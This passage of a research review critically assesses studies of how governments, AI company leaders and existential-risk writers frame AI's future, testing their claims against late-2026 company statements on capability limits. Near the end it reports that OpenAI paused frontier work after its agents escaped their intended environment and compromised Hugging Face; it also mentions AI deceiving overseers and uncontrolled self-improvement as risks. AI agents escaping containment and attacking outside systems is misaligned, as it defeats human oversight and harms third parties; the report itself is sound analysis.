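The closest thing to a replication is *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies* by Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler (2026), who analysed 22 strategies from 21 European countries, totalling 1,068 pages. Governments published all of these strategies between September 2017 and February 2020. One of the researchers had sat on three national drafting committees over six months, and the team also interviewed three policy experts who had helped write strategies.

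Bucher and colleagues began by looking for values and were struck by how often hope and fear appeared together. The Belgian strategy opens with "exciting times", soon followed by a warning that "we are at risk of falling behind". They identify three recurring narratives. In the first, governments attach values such as fairness to AI and separate good AI from bad. In the second, they make AI feel familiar and national, as the Czech government did by recalling that the writer Karel Čapek introduced the word "robot" in 1920. In the third, they contrast threats with promises to create urgency, then tell teachers, companies and officials how to respond.

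Bucher and colleagues largely confirm the four-country result. They find a "comply or perish" tone throughout the corpus, with AI described as a tide or a race to which countries must respond. But they did not count how many strategies take this tone, and they name the interaction between inevitability and emotion as a subject for future research. Their study is also not entirely independent of the four-country study, since both samples include France and Germany and both studies drew on the same Norwegian research grant.

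The two teams interpret comparisons with past technology in opposite ways. Bareis and Katzenbach hold that such comparisons suggest "human passivity and impotence". According to Bucher and colleagues, when Iceland compares AI with the industrial revolution and Cyprus compares it with the steam engine, AI becomes "knowable" and thus potentially manageable. Both interpretations are plausible. Only readers' reactions could decide between them, and neither team studied readers.

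Bucher and colleagues acknowledge that they do not trace effects on behaviour and can't measure what readers feel. Yet their central term, "entrainment", means a process in which people who engage with a text come into emotional and intellectual alignment with it. This is a claim about effects, and they support it with evidence from the texts. To back up their reading, they used a program that scores sentences as positive, negative or neutral based on their words. Austria's and Iceland's strategies scored as comparatively negative, and Germany's as comparatively neutral. The results confirm that positive and negative wording occur close together, but the program was built for social media posts, which are written differently from government documents. Because it relies on individual words, it may well score a sentence that promises better cancer treatment as negative.

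Bucher and colleagues have better evidence on motives than usual because they asked about them in three interviews. One adviser recalled a country where "it was the president who imposed the rhetoric". Another wanted to calm media "hysteria" about AI, which is almost the opposite of stirring up fear. Three interviews can support claims about motives in a few drafting processes, but not across 22 governments. Elsewhere in the paper, Bucher and colleagues say that they do not infer what the strategies' authors intended.

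### Counting across the world

Faveri and Bhasin coded a much larger set, 74 national strategies in English, including updated versions. They recorded which goals, approaches and principles each strategy contained, and kept the passage that justified each decision. Fifty-nine of the 74 aim to make the country a leader in AI, 71 support national research, and 68 endorse ethical use. The talk of leadership and competition that Bareis and Katzenbach found therefore extends beyond the four powerful countries they studied. The study doesn't show whether the talk of inevitability is equally common, because Faveri and Bhasin didn't code how governments describe the course of technology.

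Only 15 of the strategies Faveri and Bhasin studied have national security as a goal, so the geopolitical rivalry in the American and Chinese texts is not typical. Part of this difference comes from their selection rules, which admitted only documents that deal strictly with AI and cover a whole country, and so excluded both Pentagon papers. They point out that governments may discuss military AI in defence strategies instead. Human rights are a goal in 23 strategies, and fewer than 30 encourage public consultation.

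Faveri and Bhasin conclude that the strategies' commitment to ethics is broad but often shallow. This is a fair claim about the texts, although coding only for presence gives a passing sentence the same weight as a whole chapter. They also warn that ethical language without follow-through could erode public trust, but this is a claim about effects, and the strategies contain no evidence about trust.

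In *How countries write their AI futures*, an article for the LSE Business Review, Antoine and Chalmers tested the popular idea that countries follow an American, a European or a Chinese model. They scored the latest AI strategy of each of 56 countries on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. A clustering procedure then sorted countries with similar profiles into four groups.

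France and Germany fall into the same group, which fits the similarity Bareis and Katzenbach saw between them. The United States and China fall into two other, separate groups. China's group includes Japan, India and Estonia, while the American group includes Britain, Australia, Sweden, Bangladesh and Brazil. The larger comparison therefore supports the finding that the visions differ, but undermines the idea that each belongs to a particular national culture.

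This result needs careful reading because themes are much less specific than visions. A government that wants AI to shorten hospital queues and one that wants it to watch for unrest could both score highly on public services, so China and Japan can share a profile and still imagine quite different societies. The groups also depend on which themes and documents are chosen. *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2023) instead used six attributes, including data management and capacity development, and rated each as high, medium or low. Antoine and Chalmers used the American AI Action Plan of July 2025, but note that the legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have put the country elsewhere on their map. The same caution applies to the American summit report of 2018.

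Zhumadilov's *How Governments Frame Artificial Intelligence* uses language models to extract frames from the strategies of 86 countries, with people checking the results. A frame here combines a problem, its cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. In the preliminary results, governments usually combine several frames, most often with an emphasis on building capacity. Worries about sovereignty and dependence on foreign technology are concentrated among poorer countries and middle powers, whereas Washington fears losing its lead. A sample of four leading powers may therefore miss the worries about dependence.

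The studies disagree most about how governments handle risk. *Strategically Constructed Narratives on Artificial Intelligence* (Guenduez and Mettler, 2023) combined a statistical search for topics with close reading of policies from 33 countries. It found six common narratives, whose prominence varied by country and over time, and described rhetoric that serves to "either belittle the risks or exalt the opportunities of AI". Bucher and colleagues found governments using risks to create urgency. Both can be true if governments play up the risk of falling behind and play down the risks of the technology itself. But to say that governments "belittle" risks, like calling something "hype", is also to make a claim about the hazard itself, which a comparison of policy texts can't support.

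### Foucauldian readings

Bareis and Katzenbach borrow from several traditions, but some researchers have applied Foucault's ideas to AI policy more directly. In the thesis *Tekoälypolitiikka vallan kenttänä* ("AI policy as a field of power"), Tuovinen (2025) examined Finnish policy documents from 2017 to 2023, under the prime ministers Juha Sipilä and Sanna Marin. Tuovinen used Foucault's concepts of discourse, practice and subject to study the positions these documents assign to AI, analyzing individual sentences for the qualities writers attribute to AI and the assumptions they make. Covering two governments allows a comparison that most single-country studies lack.

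Other work uses Bacchi's own method, known as WPR after its guiding question, "What's the problem represented to be?" The analyst starts from a proposed remedy and works back to the problem it implies. For example, a government that responds to AI with training grants represents the problem as a shortage of skills. Pham and Davies (2024) applied the method to documents that the European Commission and its expert group on AI published between April 2018 and April 2021. Bacchi (2025) reports that they chose this wider set of documents to understand how the proposal for the European Union's AI Act "became intelligible", which is a Foucauldian question about the assumptions that made the law thinkable.

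*Between Duty and Discipline* (2026) is bolder, treating AI policy documents as both statements of ethical intent and instruments of power. It coins the term "techno-governmentality", from Foucault's word for the ways authorities steer people's conduct, and argues that the AI Act affirms human rights while its implementation builds environments that "shape human behavior in predetermined ways". This is a claim about effects, so supporting it would require observing people in those environments.

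WPR can also quickly show what strategies leave out. Applied to Faveri and Bhasin's counts, it suggests that governments mostly represent the problem as too little AI. Nearly all propose more research, and most want more capacity. Few of their remedies would make sense as a response to systems that might escape human control.

### The American plan of 2025

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, whose main title is "Winning the Race", still uses all the familiar motifs of the 2018 story. Trump's preamble, quoted by Carvao (2025) of the Harvard Kennedy School, announces "a new frontier of scientific discovery" and breakthroughs that could change the global balance of power. The legacy motif returns in the statement, highlighted by the law firm Goodwin (2025), that the United States must win the AI race "just like we won the space race".

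*Winning the AI Race* (Hine and Floridi, 2025) likewise argues that the plan continues an earlier American strategy of leadership. The agreement is more interesting because the paper analyses policy rather than discourse. But the continuity also has a simple cause, which is that some of the same people were involved. Kratsios, whose speech supplied several of the 2018 quotations, is one of the plan's three authors, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The same president and adviser used the same images seven years apart, which is weak evidence that Americans in general share their vision.

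Talk of rivalry with China extends beyond the White House. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a thematic analysis of congressional hearings from 2023 and 2024, describes an "AI nationalism" that links AI to American ideals as well as competition between states. One speaker agreed that "something needs to be done" but warned against adopting China's regulations, arguing that a state-driven approach harms the public. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds the same security language in the Action Plan and in what AI companies wrote to the government beforehand, and argues that it turns open policy choices into "binary questions of national survival".

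The wording is easy to verify, but whether it closed off any choices is a separate claim about its effects. The comparison with a race also does not settle whether the texts present AI's future as inevitable. A race has a fixed direction, but its result is open and the runners can agree to stop. Officials who make this comparison treat the arrival of powerful AI as given, but almost everything about who will control it as undecided.

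### What the studies say about catastrophe

The studies contain very little about human extinction or loss of control over AI. Bareis and Katzenbach use the phrase "doomsday scenario", but their examples are the loss of billions of jobs and an international arms race, and they attribute neither to a particular document. None of the passages they quote mentions extinction or loss of control. They cite Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book about the dangers of AI that surpasses people, but only for the history of hype and of "AI winters", periods when interest and funding collapsed. Bucher and colleagues mention superintelligence in their introduction as a concept invoked in policy documents, but the fears they then quote from the strategies are about unemployment, biased hiring, privacy, an exodus of specialists and defeat in the global race.

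The silence on catastrophic risk has at least two causes, apart from any lack of concern among governments. First, all the texts in both close-reading studies predate the public debate of 2023. Second, catastrophic risk is not among the eight themes that Antoine and Chalmers scored, so even if a strategy devoted a chapter to it, their scoring could count that chapter only under ethics or regulation, if at all.

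Some governments did address the subject. In its National AI Strategy of September 2021, the British government said it took seriously the long-term risk from AGI that is not aligned with human aims. Neither of the two close-reading samples included Britain. The American plan of 2025 emphasizes winning, but it also proposes testing the most advanced models for national security risks, such as help with making chemical or biological weapons. A researcher who coded only the preamble would miss these proposals because they appear later in the plan.

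International texts changed faster than the studies of national ones. The European University Institute (EUI) notes that officials behind the British AI Safety Summit and the G7's Hiroshima Process in 2023 described "frontier AI" as bringing humankind to a historical inflection point. The rupture motif appears again here, but in support of caution, so the motif alone does not show whether a speaker wants to speed AI up or slow it down. The G7's code of conduct even asked for evaluations of "self-replicating" models, as Lawfare, a publication on law and security, points out. In 2024 the G7's ministers gave more attention to AI's benefits and produced a paper on AI and tourism.

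## What studies of AI companies' public statements found

The leaders of AI companies have written about extinction and loss of control more openly than most governments have. Because they build the systems they warn about, they have both inside knowledge and something to sell. Researchers have mostly asked whether these leaders present powerful AI as inevitable and how they handle the risks they admit.

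### Two essays and four rhetorical moves

Barkett compares Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, published on 23 September 2024, with Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, published that October. Altman's essay is about 1,000 words long, and Amodei's is about ten times that length. Barkett reads them closely, first separately and then side by side, looking for features they share even though Altman mostly declares and Amodei mostly hedges. Barkett finds four "operations" that both men perform, but does not assess whether their forecasts are accurate.

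In "self-exemption", a writer distances himself from people who overpromise and then makes sweeping promises. Amodei begins with four reasons why he had avoided writing about AI's benefits, including that AI companies sound like propagandists when they praise AI and that he dislikes leaders who talk like "a prophet leading their people to salvation". He then predicts the end of most cancers and a doubled human lifespan. Barkett also cites Altman's admission that the age of AI "will not be an entirely positive story". But Altman concedes a risk there without distancing himself from people who overpromise, so the example belongs under a different operation. The evidence for self-exemption therefore comes from only one of the two essays.

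"Teleological naturalization" means presenting the arrival of AGI as the next step in a history that was always heading there. Altman moves from the Stone Age through farming and industry to an Intelligence Age, whose path "is paved with compute, energy, and human will". Barkett argues that a path implies a destination that exists before anyone sets out. That is a fair point about the metaphor, but Altman's path still has to be built, and he lists human will among the materials. Barkett also quotes Amodei's claim that basic moral intuitions lead to democracy and the rule of law, and that "this is where humanity was already headed". Amodei qualifies this claim in the same sentence, which begins "If not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". The claim is also about democracy rather than AGI, and Amodei says AGI would only get us there faster.

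"Qualified acknowledgment" means admitting a problem and then explaining why it won't matter much. Altman accepts that AI will change jobs but has "no fear that we'll run out of things to do", and points out that nobody today wishes to be a lamplighter. Amodei lists five limits on what intelligence can achieve, including slow physical processes, missing data and human constraints, but still guesses that AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten. Barkett grants that the list is a real attempt at analysis but thinks it serves rhetorically to make the forecast look calculated. The limits may also have lowered the forecast, since Amodei asks why the speed-up should not be a hundredfold and settles on "at least" tenfold.

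Barkett uses "implicit indispensability" to mean that a firm comes across as necessary without appearing as a business. Neither Altman nor Amodei mentions competitors, revenue or investors, and Amodei names Anthropic only twice. Barkett gives no example from Altman for this finding, but elsewhere discusses a line that fits, "we have figured out how to melt sand", which uses "we" to credit all of humanity with the work of particular companies. This is the hardest of the four findings to test, because Barkett counts Amodei's restraint as promotion, and a critic would also have called the essay an advertisement if it had named Anthropic on every page.

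### Does the similarity come from the firms' position?

Barkett's main conclusion is that OpenAI and Anthropic make the same moves partly because they share a position at the technical frontier, with huge sums at stake, little regulation and a suspicious public. Barkett infers this because the firms make these moves despite having good reasons to sound different. They compete, differ in culture and in their stated philosophies of risk, and have leaders with contrasting public images.

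Barkett allows that imitation, market pressure and a common interest in talking up the field may also contribute. The claim covers only firms that combine frontier technology with an emphasis on safety, a public role in policy and claims about the fate of civilisation. This narrow scope makes the claim easier to defend, but Barkett says no third firm fits the description, so there is no other firm on which to test it.

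Two essays can't support even the modest version of the claim. Barkett chose texts of the same genre to remove one source of variation, which is sensible for comparing styles, but it means the genre itself could explain the result. Barkett comes close to conceding this by writing that the CEO essay "has its own rhetorical logic", which requires a utopia whatever the author's misgivings. The result could also reflect imitation, since Altman published first, or a shared background, since Amodei worked at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic.

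Comparing texts across genres and writers could separate these explanations. If the same leaders don't make these moves when they write in another genre, their position alone doesn't explain the moves. If people outside frontier labs make the same moves in the same genre, the moves don't depend on being at a frontier lab.

Barkett calls the sceptic's view that the essays are signals to investors and regulators "not wrong" but incomplete, because it takes the company's interests as given. Barkett argues that a chief executive who writes about the future of civilisation also helps to create the role of "authorized steward" of that future, and the interests that come with it. Disclosure rules might be enough if the essays are only public relations, but if they create authority, Barkett thinks governments need forums in which the firms must appear as businesses with interests of their own.

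The reply depends on the claim that the essays had an effect. Anyone can claim the role of steward, but other people have to grant it, and Barkett has no evidence that they did. Barkett acknowledges this elsewhere, calling the essays attempts at an "imaginary-in-formation" rather than proof of an established one. The investor view also has the advantage of yielding a prediction, that company leaders will change their tone depending on their audience.

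### Fourteen texts by seven executives

A second study happens to contain some of the missing contrast texts. Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, scored writing by what the paper calls the AI executive elite. The doctrine of the title is an excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems, and has four components that reinforce one another:

- "Tech Goggles", or seeing social issues as technical ones
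- "Solutionism", or looking for a single fix
- "Techno-Chauvinism", or ranking technology above every other remedy
- "Cult of Technology", or a nearly religious faith in its power

Pérez-Urbina began with 19 people who control AI funding or development, and found 32 eligible texts of at least 750 words published since 2017. The final corpus has two texts from each of the seven people who had written the most. Altman, Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI run AI companies or divisions. Marc Andreessen, Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja are venture capitalists. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind are missing because speeches and social media posts were mostly ineligible.

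The coding works sentence by sentence. Twelve codes mark expressions of the doctrine, matching "anti" codes mark contradictions of it, and ten more record how the author responds to worries about AI. Pérez-Urbina converts the counts to a rate per 1,000 words, gives each code a weight of one or two, and adds up a "pro" and an "anti" total. Two scores follow:

adherence = pro − anti

balance = the smaller total / (pro + anti)

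Suppose a 2,000-word text has six sentences that call technology the driver of progress (weight two) and four that value efficiency (weight one). Per 1,000 words, that gives 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 points. If the author's responses to worries add two more points, the pro total is 10. With an anti total of 5, adherence is 5 and balance is 0.33, on a scale from 0 (one-sided) to 0.5 (even).

The paper publishes its rules and weights, so readers can challenge its judgements, which is an improvement on choosing striking quotations. But it has a single author and reports no second coder. Some of the weights are also hard to accept. Proposing a technical remedy for a danger adds two points for the doctrine, and arguing that a worry is unfounded adds one. An engineer who proposes a better test for dangerous models therefore scores as a believer, whether or not the test works.

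On average, the texts lean moderately towards the doctrine, but their scores vary widely. Andreessen's text favours it almost entirely, while Amodei's remarks at the British AI Safety Summit in November 2023 score strongly against it. In ten of the 14 texts, the author describes a nearly utopian future and treats technology as the main or inevitable driver of progress. Andreessen and Khosla, neither of whom runs an AI lab, score among the highest.

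These results count against the idea that a frontier lab's position explains its rhetoric, since investors who don't run a lab use similar rhetoric. Amodei also wrote a cautious text for a government safety summit in November 2023 and a hopeful one for his own website in October 2024, while holding the same post at the same firm. Genre and occasion seem to matter at least as much as position, which fits the investor view. But one speech is weak evidence, and a sincere person would also talk about safety at a safety summit.

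Pérez-Urbina emphasises how authors handle risk. In 13 of the 14 texts, the author acknowledges a risk and then manages, justifies or resolves it in a way that favours the doctrine. The exception is the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, where Andreessen acknowledges none. This pattern can't be a good sign of belief in the doctrine, because most people who name a danger go on to say what should be done about it, and because the pattern appears even in Amodei's safety summit text, which scores most strongly against the doctrine.

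### Where the two studies disagree

Pérez-Urbina also identifies a milder variant, "Benign Techno-Optimism". Its proponents expect wonderful things from technology but deny that progress is automatic, and they propose laws and institutions as well as technical fixes. The two examples are Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* and a 2024 article by Suleyman. Pérez-Urbina thus treats Amodei's essay as a model of how to contradict inevitability, although another researcher treats it as a model of inevitability.

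Part of the disagreement comes from the word "inevitable", which can mean either that AGI will arrive whatever anyone decides or that good results will follow. Pérez-Urbina's code mainly concerns the second belief, and someone can easily hold the first without it. But the passage Barkett relies on most also concerns good results, namely the spread of democracy. On that point Pérez-Urbina has the better case, because Barkett gives too much weight to a single phrase. Barkett notes that Amodei spends several pages on how fragile democracy is, but holds that his phrase "eternal 1991", for a lasting triumph of liberal democracy, negates them.

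Pérez-Urbina also asks whether benign optimism might be a "strategic shield" that protects the industry from harsher criticism, but offers this claim about motive only as a possibility. To support it, a researcher would have to compare what the companies say with their lobbying and product decisions, which Pérez-Urbina recommends.

### Did the executives change after ChatGPT?

Pérez-Urbina reports that the elite's language became more polarised and, on the whole, more favourable to the doctrine after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Five of the seven authors adhered to the doctrine more in their second text than in their first. Pérez-Urbina connects the shift to technical breakthroughs, commercial competition, rivalry with China and a backlash against the safety debate of early 2023.

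The corpus is too small to establish this story, though it is plausible. If each author's score were as likely to fall as to rise, five or more of the seven would rise about 23 per cent of the time. Only two authors, Pichai and Khosla, have one text from before the launch and one from after it. Taneja's texts both came before the launch, and the other four authors published both of theirs after it. Pichai and Khosla moved sharply towards the doctrine, but two people are too few to show a general shift.

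The paper also reports that four of the five texts with the strongest "Cult of Technology" language date from the recent period. But ten of the 14 texts in the corpus appeared after the launch, so one would expect three or four of any five to be recent.

Pérez-Urbina's selection rule favored two different types of text from each author, such as a blog post and a newspaper article. This gives a broader picture of each person, but differences between the two texts may come from the change of format. Pérez-Urbina also warns that audience and occasion could explain them.

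Pérez-Urbina notes that 18 of the 19 executives did not sign the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter, which called for a pause in training the most powerful systems, and treats this as a sign that they diverged from the safety debate. This outside evidence is weaker than it looks, because a person can take a danger seriously and still reject a particular remedy. Altman and Amodei did not sign the letter, but two months later both signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction.

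### Who answers for safety

Chief executives write essays for particular occasions, so the best source on the companies' routine language is *What is Safety?*, in which De, Lima and Zou (2026) analysed 75 documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They chose the companies by the popularity of their chatbots. They searched each company's website for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and collected the top 25 results. The corpus, completed by July 2025, consists of 38 updates, 28 opinion pieces and nine help or research pages.

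They coded the documents in the stages that Jäger and Maier recommend, from structure to detailed wording to an overall interpretation. Two researchers developed the codes together on samples, and one then coded the whole corpus. They give no figure for agreement between coders, but they published the documents and the codebook, so other researchers can check their work.

Their most useful finding depends on the difference between responsibility, meaning who should prevent harm, and accountability, meaning who must explain and answer for harm that has happened. The companies write a great deal about responsibility and assign it to many parties. Google calls companies "the frontline of defense from bad actors", asks governments for specific guidance, and warns about users who trust a system more than they should. OpenAI calls on policymakers to help govern AI worldwide.

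The companies are much vaguer about accountability. Google advises governments to be cautious about liability law because the wrong rules "might place unfair blame". Anthropic wants regulation to be "as surgical as possible".

The companies describe a role for governments, users and civil society, but De and colleagues conclude that the power to set priorities remains with the companies. OpenAI writes that to deal with AGI's impact on society it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", and it formed a safety committee that included Altman. Anthropic points to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to keep the company to its public mission. The companies compare their safety work with monitoring nuclear power stations and flight-testing aircraft.

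These claims about the texts are better supported than most, because the corpus is fairly large and the same pattern recurs across three companies. The finding about accountability still needs a comparison, for example with airlines' safety pages, which probably don't discuss compensation either. Companies usually set out who pays for damage in contracts, terms of use and court filings, so a safety page may be the wrong place to look.

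One passage does not fit the interpretation easily. Google wrote that some uses of AI could change society so much that leaving the standards to companies "would be undemocratic". De and colleagues argue that by treating these cases as exceptions, Google strengthens its authority over everything else. They may be right, since Google also argues that self-regulation works in the vast majority of cases. But if we take the sentence at face value, Google is asking for limits on its own power.

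The conclusions go further than the documents support. De and colleagues write that talk of participation "often masks" merely symbolic engagement, but to know that, they would need to know what the companies did with the advice they received. They acknowledge in their limitations section that they had no internal documents, that their interpretations do not generalise, and that they did not study how users understand these pages.

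### Future threats and present harms

Critics often accuse AI companies of warning about distant catastrophes to distract people from the harm their products already do. Molina Avila makes this charge against OpenAI in a dissertation that identifies three themes in the company's language: that AI is both a great benefit and a great danger, that society as a whole shares responsibility for it, and that progress in AI continues one long technological revolution. Molina Avila concludes that OpenAI emphasises future existential threats "while downplaying current real harms".

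The quotations clearly show the first theme. OpenAI's website said that superintelligence could help solve many of the world's most important problems and could also lead to "human extinction". The evidence that OpenAI downplayed present harms is much weaker. Molina Avila's table of codes records 54 references to future scenarios and 56 to inevitability, but has no code for present harms. Without that count, nobody can compare how much attention OpenAI gave to future scenarios and to present harms.

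Some of the quotations contradict the claim that OpenAI shifts attention to the future. Molina Avila cites OpenAI's wish to move discussion of risk "beyond hypothetical scenarios to concrete measurements" as an example of this shift. Another passage quotes Altman saying that GPT-4, a model already on sale, would "entirely automate away some jobs". The case that OpenAI presents itself as unusually responsible also rests partly on a senator's remark comparing the company's message to "Stop me before I innovate again", which is evidence of what the senator thought of OpenAI rather than of how the company presents itself.

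The work is a master's dissertation with one coder and a small corpus that its author trimmed to fit the theme. It deserves credit for stating its feminist standpoint and for saying that concern about present and future harms can go together, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI neglects present harms. The larger study by De and colleagues found that companies discuss a wide range of risks, from bias and misinformation to bioweapons and AI systems that deceive their overseers. Neither study measured the proportion of discussion given to present and future harms, so the distraction charge remains untested as a claim about what the companies say.

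### A check against the texts of late 2026

Barkett expects the rhetoric of the 2024 essays to persist across firms, leaders and communications strategies. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published texts that came out too late for any of these studies, which allow a rough check of this prediction. The comparison below is informal and not a published finding.

The finding that AI companies present more capable AI as inevitable would gain support if they still wrote as though it will come whatever anyone decides, and if the risks they admit made no difference to what they propose. It would be weaker if they described conditions under which development should slow down or not happen. Barkett similarly judges whether a concession is serious by whether it narrows later claims or introduces real alternatives.

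OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, signed on 30 November 2026, contains evidence for both sides. They write that "it is imperative to continue building smarter AI", and almost immediately that "we must make deliberate choices" about the world they want. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control. According to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they propose that labs agree on limits and have safeguards in place before each step up.

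The word "imperative" expresses a duty. Altman and Brockman are arguing for a course of action, and they would not need to if it were certain to happen anyway. The risk they acknowledge also changes their proposal, because without it there would be no reason for a limit.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already suggested basing such limits on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Under his proposal, reported on 23 November by Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, labs would commit not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their systems well enough.

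Anthropic's reply came on 4 December and addressed Pachocki's article rather than the statement by Altman and Brockman. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on this one. Kaplan pointed out that perplexity describes a model after the first stage of its training, so it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn, among other things, to solve science problems and write code. Kaplan also wrote that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", meaning AI that builds better AI with nobody in control. Pachocki and Kaplan disagree about how to measure a limit, but both assume that companies can choose to keep to one.

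This is hard to reconcile with Barkett's finding that futures in which development proceeds at a different pace "simply do not appear". Several of the companies' recent texts include such futures. In another policy paper, OpenAI asks for shared standards on when development should "slow or stop". Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* refers to Amodei's call for pacing the frontier.

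The companies have also become more visible as businesses. Altman and Brockman discuss AI from a "commercial perspective" and praise competition. Pachocki admits that publishing the figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Neither 2024 essay contains similar remarks.

Other parts of Barkett's description still fit. Altman and Pachocki (2026) begin *Built for broad benefit*, a plan published in June, with the sentence "Every few generations, a new technology changes everything", then describe electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s. *The Intelligence Age* makes the same appeal to historical progress. But Altman and Pachocki add that the benefits of electricity reached people unevenly, and The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*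 reports that they also call for an international body able to slow frontier development. The firms remain central in the November proposal too, since the labs would be the ones agreeing on the limits.

The check therefore counts against the strong version of Barkett's argument, that these firms' position compels them to leave out alternatives, because they still hold that position and their texts now include alternatives. The check supports a weaker version, that the firms present continued building as right and themselves as the proper people to do it.

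The comparison has the same sampling fault as some of the studies. A proposal for limits is bound to mention limits, and it belongs to a different genre from a visionary essay. A fair test would have two coders, neither knowing what result to expect, score every long public text the two firms published in 2026. The coders would also need clearer rules than Pérez-Urbina's, under which a perplexity limit could count as a technical remedy and score two points for the doctrine, or count as an agreement between companies and score two points against it.

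Events may explain the change better than any theory of rhetoric. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". By then, OpenAI had paused parts of its frontier development after its agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A company loses development time when it pauses, so a pause is better evidence of genuine concern than an essay, although a company might also pause to protect its reputation.

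## What studies of existential-risk writing found

Unlike company leaders, most writers on existential risk have no AI product to sell, although technology entrepreneurs fund some of their work. Researchers who study these writers have mostly asked whether they treat catastrophe as inevitable, and how a fairly small community gained the attention of newspapers and governments.

### Three texts from three camps

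Oldenburg and Papyshev compare an existential-risk text with one from each of two rival camps, asking the same questions about all three. The existential-risk text is *The Problem* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligent AI to wipe out humanity unless governments intervene. Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) represents the accelerationists. The third text is *Research Philosophy* (2022), by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies harms AI already causes, especially to marginalised groups.

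| Questions | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| What will society look like? Is AI a solution, a threat or an enabler of progress? | Extinction, unless governments halt or strictly regulate AI | Abundance through unlimited growth | Technology that serves marginalised communities, who may also refuse it |
| Who wins, who loses, and which values matter? | Whoever controls superintelligence wins briefly, then everyone loses; safety and survival | Builders win first and markets spread the gains; ambition and risk-taking | Elites win now, and power should be shared; care and solidarity |
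| How does AI fit into scientific and technological progress? | AI replaces people as the driver of science | Technology drives material and moral progress | Research is political and should follow community needs |
| Is AI's course fixed, or can people change it? | Disaster is virtually certain without drastic international action | Free markets lead to prosperity and regulation gets in the way | AI will entrench inequality unless communities resist |

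The study's best feature is that it applies the same questions to every camp. Critics who share DAIR's outlook rarely seem to check their own side's texts for the faults they find in MIRI's.

The texts are less comparable than the table suggests, though. DAIR's text is a research guide, with advice such as paying participants for their labour, and none of the passages Oldenburg and Papyshev quote from it contains a forecast about AI. They also write that DAIR criticises MIRI's panic and Andreessen's triumphalism as distractions from real risks. The guide dates from 2022, so it can't be a reply to texts from 2023 and 2025, and they must be relying on what DAIR's researchers have written elsewhere.

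### "Unless we act"

Oldenburg and Papyshev's main conclusion, which concerns the last row, is that all three texts assume AI's future is "both inevitable and predetermined" unless people adopt the author's own remedy. They call MIRI's narrative "explicitly fatalistic".

The word "unless" makes MIRI's forecast conditional, which answers most of the charge of fatalism. MIRI claims that catastrophe will come if companies build superintelligence as things stand, and that governments could stop them. A fatalist believes that catastrophe will come whatever anyone does, and so has no reason to propose anything. A doctor who tells a patient that an infection will be fatal without antibiotics is making the same kind of conditional forecast, and the advice to take them isn't fatalistic even if the doctor is wrong about the infection.

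Even judged by the study's own questions, all three texts leave room for choice. Oldenburg and Papyshev's example of human agency is an emphasis on "leadership, innovation, or regulation." MIRI wants regulation, Andreessen wants innovation, and DAIR wants communities to lead. The discussion of determinism is also the only one of the four in which Oldenburg and Papyshev quote no sentences from the texts.

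Oldenburg and Papyshev report that MIRI sees a narrow window for action. They could still argue that MIRI's forecast is fatalistic in practice, because only unprecedented global cooperation could prevent disaster, and nobody expects it. That criticism would be fair if MIRI thought such cooperation impossible, but they would need passages showing that MIRI doesn't believe in the window.

Their definition of determinism is also broad enough to cover their own argument. They warn that accepting deterministic narratives could hinder governance, and urge policymakers to adopt a pragmatic approach instead. Like MIRI, they describe a bad outcome that people can avoid by adopting their remedy, though they put it more mildly.

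MIRI can still be criticized for narrowness. According to Oldenburg and Papyshev, it presents a global "off-switch" for superintelligence as the only workable alternative to losing control. A reader may reasonably ask why partial measures would achieve nothing. MIRI may also be overconfident that disaster is virtually certain without drastic action, but that depends on the evidence about AI, which Oldenburg and Papyshev did not set out to assess.

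Reading one text per camp is enough to show that a prominent existential-risk organisation wants governments to halt or strictly regulate AI. It is also enough to refute generalisations, such as the claim that everyone who fears extinction wants to leave the problem to engineers. But it can't show that existential-risk writers in general are as confident as MIRI. Some clearly make weaker claims in public, since the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement gives no probability and doesn't call for a halt.

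Oldenburg and Papyshev also find determinism in government policy. They see a "subtle determinism" in the European Union's AI Act because it sorts systems into risk classes in advance. They see more of it in the American executive order of 2023, which used the amount of computing power that goes into a model as a trigger for regulation, and other varieties in Brazil, Russia and China. Used this broadly, the word covers almost any plan a government makes before events force it to. They acknowledge that they don't know whether the narratives reach policymakers through lobbying, the media or some other route, so they have shown at most a resemblance between the texts and the policies.

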